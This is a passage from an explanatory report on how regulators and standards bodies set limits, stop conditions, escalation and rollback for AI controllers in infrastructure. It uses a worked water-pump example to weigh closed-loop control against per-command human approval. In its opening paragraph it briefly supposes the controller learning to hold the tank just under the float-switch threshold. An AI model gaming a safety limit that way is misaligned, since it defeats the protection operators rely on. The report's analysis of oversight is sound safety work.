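The paper sorts AI systems by how much a failure matters and how independently the AI acts. Even a system that seems to have no direct effect on safety can affect it indirectly. In the regulators' example, AI reduces the maintenance on a reactor's turbine, the turbine trips more often, and each trip puts demand on the reactor's protection systems. The pump controller could have a similar effect if it learned to keep the tank just below 4.80 m, where ordinary waves would set off the float switch.

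CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list questions about escalation for designers to answer, including how the person or the AI recognises that intervention is needed, how control passes between them, and when and how control may return to the AI. The water company, for example, might require a manual reset or let the AI resume after an hour of normal readings. The regulators do not choose between such options, and they note that one country's acceptance of a system would not bind the others.

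More recent work has not set firmer boundaries for AI. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises a project in which regulators, operators and developers examined a hypothetical AI system for spotting anomalies in live plant data. The participants concluded that explaining the AI's decisions is not enough by itself where the safety implications are high, and that several independent layers of protection remain essential. They also recommended further work to clarify the practical boundaries for AI. The hypothetical system only monitored a plant, so the findings offer little evidence about software that controls one.

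### Unfinished work at NIST and silence in the grid rules

NIST, the US standards institute, has started a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that could eventually cover envelopes in more detail. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines the profile and proposes that it address fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses capability in stages rather than all at once. Its examples include optimisers that alert a supervisor as they degrade and monitoring systems that detect when conditions leave "verified regions of validity".

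A verified region would be useful for the pump. If engineers had tested the controller only with the town drawing between 20 and 80 litres a second, a burst main that drew 150 would put the controller outside the region, and the old controller could take over before anything else went wrong. But the note, dated April 7, 2026, describes what the profile should cover and sets no requirements. NIST is also revising the general framework the profile will build on, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

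NERC writes mandatory standards for electricity companies in North America. According to a February 2026 post on Energy Central, an industry website, almost all of NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards, which deal with security, predate generative AI and neither permit nor prohibit it. The post adds that utilities still aren't free to use AI wherever they like. A utility would have to meet the existing standards, but they would not specify when a learned controller should stop.

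### The documents side by side

| Document | Binding? | Who has to act | Action limits | Stop conditions | Escalation | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, December 2025 | No | Infrastructure owners and operators | Safe operating bounds, with values left to the owner | Thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems | A person in the loop for active control | Known good state; return to conventional automation or manual operation |
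| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for infrastructure | Providers and users of high-risk systems | No specific range | People can halt the system in a safe state; users suspend it if it presents a risk | Oversight by competent people | People can reverse an output; backup plans are one option |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from January 2027 | Mainly manufacturers | No action beyond the defined task and movement space | General rules on stopping machines | People can correct the machine at all times | Nothing specific to AI |
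| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | No | Developers, operators and regulators | Conventional systems limit inputs and outputs | Alarms for questionable performance | A planned handover to a person | Procedures for returning control to the AI |
| NIST profile (planned) | No | Infrastructure operators | Verified regions of validity | Fail-safe operation | Alerts to supervisors | Graceful degradation |
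| NERC security standards | Yes | North American grid companies | Nothing on AI | Nothing on AI | Nothing on AI | Nothing on AI |

The requirements in the rollback column are the weakest. In the documents that cover rollback, it means restoring software, reversing an output or changing who is in control. None of the documents addresses how a company would return the physical plant to an acceptable condition.

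### The dispute over closed-loop control

In closed-loop control, software reads the plant and acts on it without waiting for approval. CISA and its partners urge caution about this because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. For example, if a fault drives the pump at full speed when the level is 4.00 m, the water reaches the rim in 20 minutes, and an operator busy with another site could easily miss that.

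Google and ENEOS Materials have nevertheless put learned controllers in closed loops. Judging by what they did, they seem to think a suitable task does not need a person to approve each command, because fixed limits constrain the controller and conventional protection acts if those limits are not enough. ENEOS Materials also chose a process slow enough for people to have run it by hand. On this view, the pump can run unattended because the float switch stops it at 4.80 m, whatever the controller commands.

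Approving every command would also take a lot of labor. If each approval took one minute, a company with 20 such pumps would need 96 hours of work a day, or four people on duty around the clock. Google's operators had already found this kind of work too laborious. Approval may also add little protection. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people who come to trust a system that usually works may stop monitoring it and so no longer be an effective backup. An approver given the same false level reading the controller used would also have no reason to refuse the command.

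The weakness in the companies' position is that independent protection covers only the hazards it was designed for. The float switch cannot stop the controller from leaving the pump off until the tank is empty, or from changing the pump's speed so quickly that it sends pressure surges through old pipes. Each of these hazards needs its own protection, and the two may need to work in different ways.

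| Hazard at the pump | Time available | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow, from 4.00 m at full speed | 20 minutes | Float switch |
| Empty tank, from 3.00 m down to an outlet at 0.50 m, with the level falling by 0.03 m a minute | About 83 minutes | Low-level alarm to an operator, with the old controller as a backup |
| Pressure surge from a sudden change of speed | Seconds | Fixed limit in the pump's drive on how fast the speed may change |

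An operator with 83 minutes to act has a reasonable chance of saving the town's supply, unless the alarm arrives with hundreds of others. But nobody could approve or refuse a command in time to stop a pressure surge that has already begun. So the agencies' concern about speed is a good argument for automatic protection, but a weaker one for requiring a person to approve each command.

The agencies, however, are writing for every kind of infrastructure, including plants that have no float switch or old controller and whose operators know only roughly what their software can reach. A cautious default makes sense for them. The companies' evidence comes from a few well-chosen processes, and they have published little about how often operators had to step in. It is probably fairest for a person to approve the pump's limits and any change to them, and for the controller to choose speeds within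 those limits without further approval. The water company should first have to show which protection would act against each hazard and that it would act in time.
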